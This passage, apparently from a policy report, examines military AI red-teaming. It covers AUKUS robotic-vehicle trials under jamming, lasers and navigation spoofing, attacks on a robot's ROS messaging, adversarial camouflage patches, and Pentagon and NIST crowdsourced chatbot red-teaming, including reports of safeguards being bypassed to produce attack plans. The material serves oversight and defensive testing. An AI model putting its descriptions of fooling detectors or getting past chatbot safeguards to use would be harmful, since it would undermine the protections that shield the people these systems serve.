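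### TORVICE

Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States ran the trial under their AUKUS security pact. The trial ran from September 4 to October 5, 2023, at the Cultana Training Area in South Australia, a spokesperson for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) told the defense publisher Janes (Savage, 2024). The British brought two Vikings, six-wheeled robots that can carry 750 kilograms. The Americans brought a Jeep and two Ford Raptors running the US Army's autonomy software.

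The vehicles were unarmed and stood in for robotic missile launchers and other ground robots, according to US Indo-Pacific Command's *AUKUS Defense Scientists Test Robotic Vehicles* (2024). The Australians used three kinds of attack: electronic warfare, lasers and disruption of the vehicles' navigation. Officials haven't described the attacks in detail, but the lasers were presumably meant to dazzle the vehicles' cameras. A false navigation signal can send a vehicle off course. If the signal wrongly places the vehicle 50 meters east of its route, for example, the vehicle will steer west, away from the route.

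All three attack the vehicles' inputs and links. No official account mentions adversarial patches, decoys or poisoned training data. The trial therefore seems to have tested how the vehicles coped with missing or false inputs, rather than whether their vision models could resist patterns computed to fool them.

The trial tested whether vehicles could complete their missions and stay connected to the network, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS trials artificial intelligence in robotic vehicles* (2024). Dstl's *AUKUS trial advances AI and autonomy collaboration* adds that the vehicles carried out many missions under attack, including route reconnaissance. Both outcomes are easy to count, so the scientists probably know how much each attack lowered the completion rate, though they have not published it. Dstl says the trial aimed to find and resolve vulnerabilities, but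 it names none and describes the benefits in the future tense.

Kimberly Sablon, the Pentagon official responsible for trusted AI, said the partners had "performed rigorous red teaming" of their AI systems "during this exercise". She had just mentioned an earlier AUKUS trial in England, so it isn't entirely clear which exercise she meant. She more likely meant TORVICE, because public accounts of the English trial describe no attacks.

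### What the first TORVICE trials disclosed

The US Army and Australia had worked on TORVICE before it became an AUKUS project (Breaking Defense, *AUKUS nations take aim at robotic ground vehicles*, 2024). More detail is public about the earlier work. In 2016, American engineers in Michigan operated a self-driving Jeep at the Woomera Test Range in South Australia over a satellite link. According to Aliotta's *Using long-distance control, Army tests robotic vehicle along challenging Australian terrain* (2016), the plan was to measure normal performance first and bring in an Australian red team later. SABER also measures normal performance before bringing in a red team.

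The delay on the link was about one second. At 20 km/h, the Jeep would travel more than five meters in that time. Earlier tests and simulations had shown that a delay of only 0.1 to 0.3 seconds made remote steering much less effective, so the program's leader concluded that a vehicle so far away needed some autonomy. An enemy who can't block the link to a remotely driven vehicle by jamming could still make the vehicle hard to drive by delaying the signal slightly.

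The Jeep's sensors detected rocks and trees well but had trouble with potholes and ditches. From a distance, the near edge of a ditch hides most of the hole, and by the time the sensor can see into it, the vehicle may be too close to stop. An enemy could exploit this by digging ditches. Off-road software has improved a lot since 2016, but a ditch would still be an easy test for a red team to try.

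These findings came from the baseline, before anyone attacked the Jeep. The engineers planned to start looking for cyber vulnerabilities in late 2017, and no results from that phase seem to be public.

### Attacking the messages inside a robot

One published experiment does have numerical results. In *Trusted Operations of a Military Ground Robot*, Santoso and Finn describe attacking a small research robot developed by the US Army. The experiment is easy to mistake for part of the 2023 trial because a contract with nearly the same name funded it, but that contract dates from 2018.

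The robot runs ROS 1, the first version of the Robot Operating System, which is free software that many civilian and military robots use. The robot's programs exchange messages by topic. For example, a steering program might publish speed commands to a topic that the program driving the wheels subscribes to. ROS 1 doesn't encrypt these messages and does little to check who sent them. In a man-in-the-middle attack, an intruder gets between the two programs and reads or changes the messages.

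Santoso and Finn recorded the robot's network traffic with and without the attack, converted it into images and trained a neural network to tell the two kinds of traffic apart. The network was at least 99% accurate, with a false-positive rate of at most 2%. The paper's figure is for detecting an attack, although the University of South Australia (2023) announced it as 99% success in preventing one.

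Even a 2% false-positive rate could be a problem. If the software checked the traffic once a second during an hour-long mission and an attack lasted ten seconds, it would detect the attack about ten times and raise about 72 false alarms, so only about one alarm in eight would be real. A robot that stopped at every alarm would stop more than once a minute on average. Waiting for three alarms in a row would almost eliminate the false ones if errors were independent, but errors in neighboring seconds probably aren't.

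The network also learned the signature of the attack it was tested on. A different attack might not look similar enough to trigger an alarm. The AI's job was to detect attacks on the robot's messaging system, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether an enemy could fool the AI that drives a vehicle.

*Exploring reinforcement learning for incident response in autonomous military vehicles* (2024) examines what a vehicle should do after it detects an attack. The researchers used a THeMIS, a robot from the Estonian company Milrem. Ukraine has received seven that were set up to evacuate casualties. The researchers argue that such vehicles will become intelligence targets, and that an enemy could use what it learns in later attacks. They assume that the enemy has already planted a compromised component through a supplier and that another system has detected it. Studying response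 separately from detection is reasonable, but with a detector that raised 72 false alarms an hour, even a good response would often do more harm than the attack.

### Drone trials without an enemy

The other AUKUS trials focused on finding targets and sharing data. At Upavon in England in April 2023, drones searched for vehicles including a British Challenger 2 tank and an Eastern Bloc troop carrier (Savage, 2023). Engineers retrained the AI models during flight and exchanged them between the three countries' drones (Australian Department of Defence, 2023). The partners did similar work at a Project Convergence exercise in the United States, where a team on the ground worked on models to detect targets for simulated strikes. Australian Department of Defence (2024) gives no detection rates. At an exercise in Australia in July 2025, the partners used AI on air, land and sea vehicles to help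 delay a simulated amphibious landing.

The Army Warfighting Experiment 2026 took place on Salisbury Plain, a British training area, in March 2026. According to the British Army's *Strength in swarms* (2026), the three AUKUS countries prepared for two weeks and took turns flying missions in the third. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics* reports that operators launched up to six drones at a time, compared with two in earlier exercises. The drones searched woodland for targets in almost continuous rain.

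Neither account describes the swarms facing decoys, jamming or an opposing force. The British Army mentions jamming only as a reason to want autonomous drones, because enemies in Ukraine have become good at blocking the signals between drones and pilots. The public evidence suggests the swarms faced ordinary field conditions, not deliberate deception. Rain and trees are a fair test of distribution shift, but not of how the software would handle an opponent who adapts as it improves.

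The soldiers also refined the models during the experiment by repeatedly identifying and confirming targets. A better score might therefore only mean that the models had learned those woods. The same doubt applies to the Shrike app at Fort Polk, which had already scanned the vehicles it later had to find.

Fast retraining could be a useful defense. Dstl's *Developing drone technology for future warfare* describes ANVIL, a vision system that soldiers can adapt to new targets or conditions within 24 hours. It is built on AUKUS technology, and three British Army units are getting it. An opposing force could test whether 24 hours is fast enough by changing its camouflage every day, but no such test seems to be public.

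In May 2025, the British also announced the results of a large trial at Portland Harbour, in which scientists and military personnel recorded camera, infrared and radar data for five days. The trial mainly collected data, which may have made later detectors more accurate, but the UK government's *Largest ever UK defence AI trial conducted across land, sea and air* doesn't mention a red team.

### Patches and camouflage in Europe

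Dstl worked with Advai, a British company, on printed patterns that make vision software mislabel or miss a vehicle, according to *Breaking AI to Make it Better*, from the Defence and Security Accelerator (DASA), a British government body that funds defense technology. In April 2025, Advai was finishing a second phase of the work. David Sully, its chief executive, said the company could compute patterns with or without access to the vision model, and make them resemble existing patterns so that people would be less likely to notice them.

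If the patterns work outdoors, they would be a significant advance, because the Dutch researchers who hid aircraft on a screen found that a less colorful patch was much weaker, and RAND's printed patches mostly failed in the desert. But Sully was describing his own product on the website of DASA, which had funded it and published no test figures.

Advai also helped to run part of a 2024 British military cyber competition, which had more than 1,000 participants. *Advai enlisted to teach Army Adversarial AI* (Carruthers, 2024) describes a scenario in which participants analyzed AI models from an enemy laptop and learned to disrupt an object detector. They used the same skills as a red team, but practiced on a fictional enemy's AI rather than looking for flaws in their own. They also had the model itself, which an enemy in the field might not have.

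*AI – Resistant Camouflage*, from Belgium's Royal Military Academy, outlines a project to find weaknesses in detectors and field-test printed patterns in different light. The outline contains no results. A later phase would cover movement, including software that recognizes people by their gait. The project would look systematically for the kind of weakness that the Marines who somersaulted past DARPA's robot may have exploited by guesswork.

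Physical tests are scarce partly because they take a lot of work. *AutoDetect* (2025), a paper on finding poisoned images in the training data of military object detectors, calls for large datasets of real patches in operational settings but acknowledges that these are slow and difficult to make. It also leaves open whether poisoning is a realistic threat to these detectors. No NATO-run red-team test of an AI model seems to be public. Hedgehog 2025, the NATO countries' exercise in Estonia, doesn't count as one because AI had no reported part in finding the vehicles.

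### Real and fake targets in China

In August 2023, a drone regiment of China's air force added "real and fake targets" to its drills, and its pilots had to tell them apart. This account comes from the Defense One article on Chinese counter-AI warfare, in which American analysts draw on Chinese military sources. The drill as described tested pilots, and the article doesn't mention recognition software in the drones or how many decoys the pilots mistook for real targets.

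In the article's other exercise, at Zhurihe, a training base in the Gobi Desert, the Blue Force fired on what it took for Red's artillery. Many of the guns were decoys, and Red had also imitated the signatures of other units and troops. Blue's fire revealed where its own guns were, and more than half of its fire units had been destroyed by the time exercise control stopped the fight. An American brigade at Hohenfels used much the same trap in January 2025.

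In Chinese exercises, unlike American ones, Red is usually the home side and Blue plays the enemy. So at Zhurihe, as at the American training centers, the unit in training fooled the opposing force. It was practicing how to deceive an opponent's sensors, while the 2023 drill prepared China's own pilots to recognize deception.

The article mixes reports from Chinese sources with the analysts' own conclusions, and they deserve different amounts of trust:

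| Subject | What the article attributes to Chinese sources | What the analysts add or infer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drone drill, August 2023 | The regiment added real and fake targets | The drill is an example of China putting counter-AI ideas into action |
| Zhurihe exercise, undated | Red's commander described decoy guns and "professional stand-ins" | The decoys fooled AI-assisted targeting, though it's unclear whether the commander mentioned AI |
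| *PLA Daily*, May 2025 | The best way to defeat an enemy's AI is to attack its data, algorithms and computing power together | China treats enemy AI as a set of targets and assigns work against each part |

The inference about the drill is the weakest. The drill took place 21 months before the *PLA Daily* article, and air forces trained pilots to spot decoys long before they had AI. The idea could be older than the article, but the drill alone isn't evidence that it is. The Zhurihe case would be much stronger if the commander's report listed which targets the software had labeled as guns and which Blue's soldiers had chosen themselves.

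Later Chinese studies connect decoys to automated recognition more directly. One from 2024 proposes a way for underwater drones attacking a surface ship to detect and ignore acoustic decoys, which imitate a ship's noise. Studies of air defense against very low-flying aircraft also discuss decoys and false signatures together with AI-aided recognition. Defense One reports no trial results from any of these studies.

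Chinese military writers also worry about their own side's trust in AI. In April 2025, *PLA Daily* warned that commanders could become dependent on AI, and recommended adding deception to simulations so that commanders could practice overruling bad advice. It is not known whether instructors record how often officers reject wrong recommendations and how often they reject right ones. Such records would be better evidence about human review than any American exercise has made public.

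### Who attacks, and what gets published

| Program | Who attacks | What they attack | What is public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TORVICE, 2023 | Australian government scientists | British and American robotic vehicles | Vehicles, dates and types of attack |
| Army Warfighting Experiment 2026 | Nobody, in the public accounts | Nothing | Number of drones and field conditions |
| Dstl's work with Advai | A contractor | Vision models | The company's claims |
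| Santoso and Finn's experiment | University researchers | Messages inside a research robot | Accuracy and false-positive rate |
| Chinese drone drill, 2023 | Probably the regiment's own trainers | Drone pilots' judgment | That the drill took place |
| Zhurihe exercise | Red Force | Blue's sensors and, reportedly, its AI-assisted targeting | Share of Blue's fire units lost |

TORVICE comes closest to SABER because scientists from one country attacked other countries' machines. This gave the attackers some independence, which SABER lacks because its government team grades its own attacks. However, that independence is of little use to outsiders if the scores aren't published.

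Official news stories are written to show success. Government announcements presented both the Upavon and Project Convergence trials as firsts. The UK government's *AUKUS takes another step forward with real-time AI trials* calls the second trial successful and its exchange of data and control "seamless", but gives no error rate for the AI. A press officer would have little reason to report that a laser had blinded a Viking, even though finding such a failure would have been a good use of the trial. Chinese military media have the same incentive to show success, and a commander explaining his own trap is not a neutral source.

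A lack of published results is not evidence that no tests occur. The British may have jammed the drones on Salisbury Plain and left it out of the article, and China may have measured how often its software accepts decoys. Such results would be useful to an enemy, so the forces that test most thoroughly may publish the least.

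## Crowdsourced red teaming: the Pentagon's chatbot pilots

In the fall of 2024, more than 200 people, including military clinicians and healthcare analysts, probed three large language models for flaws that could matter in military medicine and produced more than 800 findings. The Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), which both promotes and tests AI across the department, sponsored the exercise through its Crowdsourced AI Red-Teaming (CAIRT) Assurance Program. Earlier that year, the same program had paid members of the public to find bias in a chatbot.

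The two events covered generative AI, which SABER and the Department of Defense's manual for operational tests both leave out.

### Why ask a crowd?

A chatbot accepts any sentence, so a small team can try only a tiny share of what users will type. People who don't know the subject will also miss many of its errors. If a chatbot summarizes a two-page clinical note and leaves out a penicillin allergy, an engineer might not notice because the summary is fluent, but a nurse would look for the allergies first.

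CDAO argues, in a press release reposted by OrangeSlices AI as *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*, that a crowd supplies a lot of data and many points of view, including those of people the system may later serve. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, add that developers' own red teams tend to rely on the developers' categories of harm and may be too alike to notice other kinds. Several of them work for Humane Intelligence, the nonprofit that ran the medical exercise, so they have a stake in the method, but the argument is still plausible.

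But clinicians are poor stand-ins for an enemy. A doctor who enters a realistic case and gets a bad summary has found an ordinary error, which is useful to know about. An enemy might instead hide an instruction in a document that the chatbot will later summarize. No public account of the medical exercise mentions anyone trying that.

### A bounty for bias

The 2024 bounty was modeled on bug bounties, which pay outside hackers for reporting software flaws. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon kicks off public bounty for biased chatbots* names ConductorAI, Bugcrowd and BiasBounty.AI as partners. Anyone could enter, and MilitarySpot notes that participants needed no coding experience. The event was due to run from January 29 to February 27 with $24,000 in prizes, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon’s new bug bounty seeks to find bias in AI systems* (2024).

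The most detailed account comes from the winner, a security researcher named Keith who blogs as securingdev, in *Hacking AI Bias while Hacking Human Bias*. A finding went through several steps:

1. The tester invented a task that the Pentagon might plausibly give a chatbot, such as choosing people from a roster for officer training, and typed it into a chat window connected to an open-source model.
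2. If the answer favored or discriminated against a legally protected group, the tester pressed a "submit report" button.
3. Bugcrowd's staff tried to reproduce the answer and gave the report a priority.
4. ConductorAI scored it against a rubric. In some cases, "the client" also reviewed a finding and could reject it.

The first 35 people to produce five valid findings moved on to a second round, where most of the money went to the top three.

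Keith reports that the model discriminated against pregnant women and favored companies led by men with Anglo-Saxon names. When he asked it to pick candidates for medical research, it chose young men, although he had told it to select a diverse group. He concludes that hidden instructions can't remove a bias that comes from the training data. One model is too little evidence for that conclusion, but his example shows that a developer can't assume such an instruction works.

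His best-known trick was to make the model pick the same three people out of five, ten times in a row. He put the chance of this happening randomly below 0.06%. It is far lower, because there are ten possible groups of three, and the chance that nine more random picks would all match the first is one in a billion. The calculation rules out only random choice, since a model that always chose the three best-qualified people, or the first three on the list, would be just as consistent.

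To show bias, a tester needs a control run with only the names swapped. Keith writes that he was doing this by the end, but he doesn't give the results.

The judging frustrated Keith. The organizers had no standard list of bias types and no clear guidelines for deciding whether an answer was biased. They dismissed some findings because the model had hedged with words like "might" or "likely", including an answer that women were "likely to be caretakers in the home". About a dozen other findings had been accepted but were marked "Not Applicable" when he asked Bugcrowd to correct their priority. Keith was hardly a neutral witness to decisions about his own entries, but he won and spoke well of the organizers, so he had little reason to invent the problem.

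CDAO doesn't appear to have published the number of findings, the share it accepted or the name of the model. Keith alone submitted 150. The office said a second bias bounty would "soon follow", but there is no public sign that it took place.

### The medical pilot

Unlike the first exercise, the second offered no prize money and recruited people from within the military health system. The Defense Health Agency's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025) dates it to the fall of 2024, and officials announced the results on January 2, 2025.

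Volunteers tested two possible uses of chatbots, summarizing clinical notes and giving medical advice. A Pentagon spokesperson explained in DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare system’* that the volunteers acted out realistic situations with fictional patients. This protected patients' privacy, but invented notes are probably tidier than real ones, with fewer abbreviations and contradictions. A model that summarizes invented notes well could still do badly on real ones, which would be another case of distribution shift.

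The spokesperson said the findings included demographic bias but gave no examples. A hypothetical example is a chatbot that tells a man with chest pain to go to the emergency room but tells a woman with the same symptoms to rest. As with the bounty, the tester would have to enter both versions to find the bias, because either answer might look reasonable by itself.

DefenseScoop also asked which models the volunteers had tested. The spokesperson answered that the organizers had masked the names to prevent bias. That is a good reason to hide the names from volunteers, who might be lenient with a favorite product, but it doesn't explain why they stayed secret afterwards. The office could also have published separate results for each model without naming them.

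### What 800 findings could mean

The official description is "findings of potential vulnerabilities and biases", and "potential" suggests that reviewers had not confirmed all of them. Even if every finding was valid, readers cannot calculate a failure rate from the total because the number of attempts is not public.

If 200 volunteers each made 10 attempts, the 800 findings would come from 2,000 attempts, a failure rate of 40%, and no hospital should use the models. If each volunteer made 100 attempts, the rate would be 4%, which might be tolerable for a first draft that a doctor checks, but not for advice given directly to patients.

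The total can't rank the models either. Suppose the 20,000 attempts were divided unevenly:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Findings | 400 | 250 | 150 |
| Attempts | 12,500 | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| Findings per 100 attempts | 3.2 | 5.0 | 6.0 |

Model A has the most findings and the lowest failure rate. Even the failure rates can be compared fairly only if volunteers of similar skill tried similar tasks on each model.

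Findings also differ in severity. A summary that omits a penicillin allergy could kill someone, while one that calls a female colonel "sir" could not, yet each could count as one finding.

Some findings are also duplicates. If 30 volunteers notice that a model drops allergies, the office may have 30 findings but only one flaw to fix. Duplicates do help to estimate how many flaws the crowd missed. Suppose the office splits the volunteers into two groups. One finds 120 different flaws and the other finds 100, of which 60 are the same. The second group has therefore found half of the first group's flaws. If it also found half of all flaws, there are about 200 in total. The groups together found 160, so about 40 remain. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The true number of remaining flaws would probably be higher, because some flaws are harder to find than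 others and both groups would tend to miss the same ones.

Such an estimate would support CDAO's claim of breadth much better than the raw total does. The 800 findings average about four per volunteer, but five or six people as productive as Keith could have submitted them all.

### What NIST wrote down

Humane Intelligence also helped NIST with a public red-teaming exercise in September and October 2024, part of a pilot called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). Much more is known about how that exercise worked. Kennedy and colleagues report that 457 people enrolled and attacked three language models online. Across the whole pilot, five organizations submitted seven applications, according to the report Amironesei, Godil and colleagues wrote for NIST.

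Red teamers tried to make a chatbot reveal television spoilers, suggest a meal that broke the user's dietary restrictions, or give false travel information, such as driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu. According to the instructions reproduced by NIST (2025), the spoilers stood in for private or dangerous information, the meals for risks of personalization such as harmful bias, and the travel advice for confident falsehoods. These substitutes make the tests safe to run in public, but a model that withholds spoilers may not withhold a patient's records as reliably.

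NIST also defined failure in advance. A chatbot broke its rules if it released prohibited content or withheld permitted content. Without the second criterion, a chatbot that refused every request would get a perfect score. In medicine, refusing to tell a medic the correct dose could do as much harm as giving the wrong one.

After each task, NIST asked red teamers how many attacks they had tried, how many had worked and how much effort it took. The medical pilot's results lack a count of attempts. NIST's counts relied on the red teamers' memory, though, which is less reliable than a computer log.

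Trained annotators then read the pilot's 508 dialogues. Among annotations with a clear answer, 185 of the 630 initial ones (29%) reported a violation, as did 49 of the 267 (18%) that NIST calls calibrated, which were presumably made after the annotators had agreed on their standards. The two sets may cover different dialogues, so stricter judging may not explain the whole drop. If a similar difference in standards applied to the medical pilot, 800 findings could easily have become 500.

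| | Bias bounty, early 2024 | Medical pilot, fall 2024 | NIST red teaming, fall 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | Members of the public | Over 200, including clinicians and analysts | 457 US residents enrolled |
| Task | Find bias against protected groups | Probe note summaries and medical advice | Break rules in three everyday scenarios |
| Who judged | Bugcrowd, ConductorAI and "the client" | Not public | Trained annotators |
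| Public results | One winner's account | Total number of findings | Annotation counts and example risk scores |

NIST has not always published its results. In October 2024, a follow-up brought about 40 researchers to a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, where they found 139 new ways to get around the safeguards of several AI systems, a figure as hard to interpret as the 800. The Decoder reports that political pressure kept the results secret. One participant confirms in *unofficial publication* (2025) that the group wrote a report on the vulnerabilities that was never published.

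### The promised test sets

CDAO said the medical pilot would lead to benchmark datasets for evaluating future products. This was its strongest argument for the method, because a good test set can be reused on every new model, unlike a list of flaws in three 2024 models, which soon goes out of date.

To build a test set, the office would turn each confirmed finding into a fixed prompt and a description of an acceptable answer. It would also need prompts that the three models handled well, because a set made only of their failures would make them look worse than an equally weak model that failed on different prompts.

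NIST's example scores suggest that a fixed set of prompts can't fully replace people, though. The scores run from 0 to 10, with higher numbers meaning more risk. Based on annotators' answers, one travel application scored 0.72 on five fixed prompts but 3.52 on its dialogues with red teamers. A meal planner scored higher on the fixed prompts, with 6.30 on eight of them and 3.74 with red teamers. The scores combine slightly different questions and the sets of prompts were tiny, but anyone who used only the fixed prompts would have thought the travel application much safer than it was.

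Neither the medical test sets nor the playbook seems to be public. The playbook was supposed to help other parts of the department run their own crowdsourced exercises. The office released guidance called the GenAI Toolkit, described in CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024), but it did so three weeks before the spokesperson said the playbook was still in production. CDAO also promises a different red-teaming guidebook, on people working with machines, "in the near future" on an undated page titled *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*.

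The office may be using the test sets internally. Companies could train their models on the answers if the sets were published, which is a good reason to withhold them, but that reason doesn't apply to a playbook. In September 2026, NIST published a similar document, a manual for planning evaluations like its own pilot.

### Chatbots for three million people

The department no longer treats chatbots as an experiment. In December 2025, it launched GenAI.mil, a portal that initially offered Google's Gemini, and it added versions of ChatGPT and Grok on August 31, 2026. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors are eligible to use it. Almost 1.7 million people had used it by July, according to *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley,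 2026).

ChatGPT joined after "months of security testing", according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). All three products have cleared Impact Level 5, the department's highest authorization for storing and processing sensitive unclassified data. That standard mainly covers data protection, so a chatbot could meet it and still leave the allergy out of a summary.

No red-team results for the GenAI.mil versions seem to have been published, and there is no public sign of a third CAIRT exercise. Slides from September 2025 by Johnson (2025), who had led the medical pilot for CDAO, still listed developing red teaming for frontier AI among the office's activities. But CDAO's web page on the subject, *AI Assurance*, contains only a heading and the words "Coming Soon". The program may have ended, changed its name or continued without public disclosure.

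The closest public evidence comes from GAO. *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, November 2026) reported that the safeguards on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had failed to stop federal investigators from developing detailed attack plans. The article's summary doesn't suggest that the investigators tested the military versions, which may have different safeguards. The risk in military use is also different, since a logistics officer is unlikely to ask for a terrorist plot but may well rely on a wrong inventory figure.

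Officials told DefenseScoop that staff who had never seriously used a language model were being told to start using one without clear guidance. *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, recommends red teaming before deployment and a permanent benchmarking program run by CDAO. It is too late to red-team the models already on the portal before deployment, but the department could still test them now, along with every update.

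CDAO also has a much bigger crowd to draw on. If one GenAI.mil user in a thousand volunteered, it would have about 1,700 testers, roughly eight times as many as in the medical pilot. The office could assign them to the three chatbots at random, log every attempt and have specialists judge the answers without knowing which chatbot wrote them. This would give it a failure rate for each chatbot, and the logs would contain most of the material for a test set.

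## Who can stop a system, and what happens after a flaw is found

A red team that fools a detector can usually only report the flaw. Someone else decides whether to repair the system, restrict its use or field it as it is.

### Who tests and who decides

In the United States, most of the duties for AI appear in the Department of Defense manual for operational tests, which took effect in December 2024.

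| Office | Part in testing | Power over the system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Program office | Buys the system, gives testers the training data and technical details, sets the conditions for retests after fielding | Can hold the system back for repairs |
| Each service's operational test agency | Runs tests with typical users | Reports the results |
| Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) | Issues guidance and helps develop common test tools | Mostly advisory in the manual |
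| Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) | Oversees tests of the programs on an oversight list | Production of a major weapon must wait for the Director's report |
| Milestone decision authority, a senior acquisition official | Receives the reports | Decides whether the program goes ahead |

The Director's independence matters because the program manager controls much of what the testers see and has the strongest reason to finish on time.

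The Director has no veto, however. The U.S. Code's *Title 10* bars major weapon programs from going past low-rate initial production (the first small batches) until operational testing is complete. The U.S. Code (2019) also required that the Secretary of Defense and the defense committees in Congress receive the Director's report before the final production decision. Neither rule requires a good result, so a program with a terrible report can go ahead once they have received it. If the Pentagon wants to use a system sooner, the 2019 text requires the Director to report at that point but doesn't forbid the early use.

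The U.S. Code sets a similar condition for realistic tests of survivability and lethality. This is probably the strongest legal basis for AI red teaming, because the manual requires these tests to include poisoning and evasion attacks. Testers should therefore have tried such attacks on any program the law covers before full production, unless the Director approved an exception. But the manual sets no minimum score for a system under attack. The production rules presumably don't cover a small Army-made app like Shrike, which looked for vehicles under nets at Fort Polk.

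The manual also excludes reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. A drone that learned to maneuver that way would be outside its scope, as chatbots are.

### A smaller test office

Congress created the Director's office in 1983, after the M16 rifle malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed its tests, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026). In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office. He wrote that redundant and non-essential functions were slowing the delivery of weapons, and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year (Department of Defense, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, 2025).

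*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, found that the changes streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests. Some of the remaining staff had to take on more programs, or programs in fields they didn't know. They told the auditors that this made weapons more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. Their judgment is plausible, though it comes from people who had just lost colleagues and is not a count of missed flaws.

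The office has regained some of the civilian posts it lost, according to the GAO audit. It had 89 authorized civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. Its cyber assessment program, probably the part closest to red teaming, went from 10 posts to 5 and then back to 9. The oversight list also shrank, from 265 programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. The office had about three listed programs per civilian post before the cuts and nearly four in January 2026.

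Sources differ on the testing office's initial staffing. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) gives 82 civilians, while the letter from Senator Warren's office gives 126 authorized posts and omits the recovery to 45.

These figures cover all weapons, not only those with AI. AI programs may be more exposed than most to gaps in oversight, because new software often reaches soldiers as a prototype. The "middle tier" is a fast route for prototypes and rapid fielding, and in February 2026 the oversight list included only 15 of its about 110 programs. Some of the Director's staff told GAO that the services could use this route to avoid certain tests.

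The public now also sees less of the office's work. By July 31, 2026, the office had taken all its unclassified annual reports off its website (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*), including the latest, the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (DOT&E, 2026), which was only a few months old. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross demanded the reports' return, pointing out that the Director must give Congress an unclassified version. The law they quote covers delivery to Congress, not publication online, so the office may be technically complying. But outsiders have lost one of the few regular sources of information about which systems failed their tests.

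### What Congress has asked for

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2026, enacted in December 2025, requires the Secretary to request enough money for the Director's legal duties and sets new deadlines for AI.

In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), Congress gave the Pentagon 180 days, until mid-June 2026, to adopt a security policy for AI. The policy must address model tampering, model theft and hidden instructions in a chatbot's input, and set standards for testing and auditing. A report to Congress on existing practices and their gaps was due by August 31, 2026.

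In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), Congress ordered a team led by CDAO to write a common assessment framework by June 2027. The Secretary must then use it to assess every major AI system by January 2028. A major system must have at least 500 users a year and a link to an important information system, among other conditions. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot portal, easily has enough users. A targeting tool with 300 trained operators would not count, even if its mistakes could do great damage.

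The section calls for a process to review and approve uses of AI, which could become a power to refuse them. It doesn't mention red teaming or specify what should happen to a system that performs badly. It also doesn't name the Director's office among the team's members, although the Secretary may add it.

Congress can also stop a system. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes a ban on AI from DeepSeek and from companies in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The ban is based on who made the AI rather than on test findings. The Secretary can grant waivers for purposes that include research and evaluation, so testers could still study those models.

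Some lawmakers want faster deployment as well as more scrutiny. The House Armed Services Committee's fiscal 2027 proposals include a framework for deploying AI models rapidly.

### Flaws that nobody can patch

In ordinary cybersecurity, the routine for a new flaw is to tell the maker, wait for a patch and then publish. Sinha and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, argue that this routine needs changes for AI because many AI flaws have no known patch.

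They compare such flaws to Spectre, a family of weaknesses in computer processors, and to the insecure protocol that routes traffic across the internet. Engineers can't fully repair either, so they block known attacks, make new ones harder to carry out and add other layers of defense.

Sinha and colleagues therefore suggest recording an unpatchable flaw as a class, with each working attack listed under it. For a truck detector, the class might be "a printed pattern can hide a vehicle". If the developers retrain the model against one pattern, they can mark that pattern as fixed, but the class stays open. A program office that kept only one entry could easily mark the whole flaw as fixed too early.

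They also want AI red teams to adopt the rules of engagement that cyber red teams use. These written terms, agreed before the test, set its scope, the enemy to imitate, the limits on the attackers and who will receive the findings. The host organization promises the red team legal protection and states what it wants to learn, and the red team agrees to stay within the limits and report what it finds. In a test of a robotic vehicle, the terms might cover whether the team may steal the model and who calls a halt if the vehicle heads toward people.

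One argument for sharing findings rests partly on a case from the software industry. Researchers told OpenAI about a way to extract training data from its model, and OpenAI fixed the flaw, but Google later released models with the same weakness. Similarly, if the Army and the Navy bought detectors based on the same public model and only the Army's red team tested one, the Navy's detector could keep a flaw that the Army had found and fixed.

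Cyber teams usually expect to publish flaws after a grace period, which makes sense if users can install a patch in the meantime. Publishing an unpatchable weakness in a detector that soldiers already use would mainly help the enemy. The military would probably have to share flaws through a restricted list that goes to every program office with a similar model. Sinha and colleagues allow for longer delays and more coordination, but their paper is not specifically about weapons.

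Some people think AI needs its own disclosure centers and bounty programs because cybersecurity's rules would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. Sinha and colleagues reply that real attackers don't distinguish between AI and ordinary software. That is a good reason to test the two together, but a weaker reason to copy cybersecurity's disclosure rules, which are based on the assumption that a patch is coming.

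### Pressure inside the organization

Rules of engagement won't help much if a manager writes them to keep the red team away from the awkward parts. Majumdar and colleagues want red teams to examine organizations as well as models, and to start before anyone has built anything, by asking whether the problem needs AI at all. They write that red teaming is "merely a performative exercise" unless someone then tracks each finding, ranks it, fixes it and checks that the fix caused no new problem.

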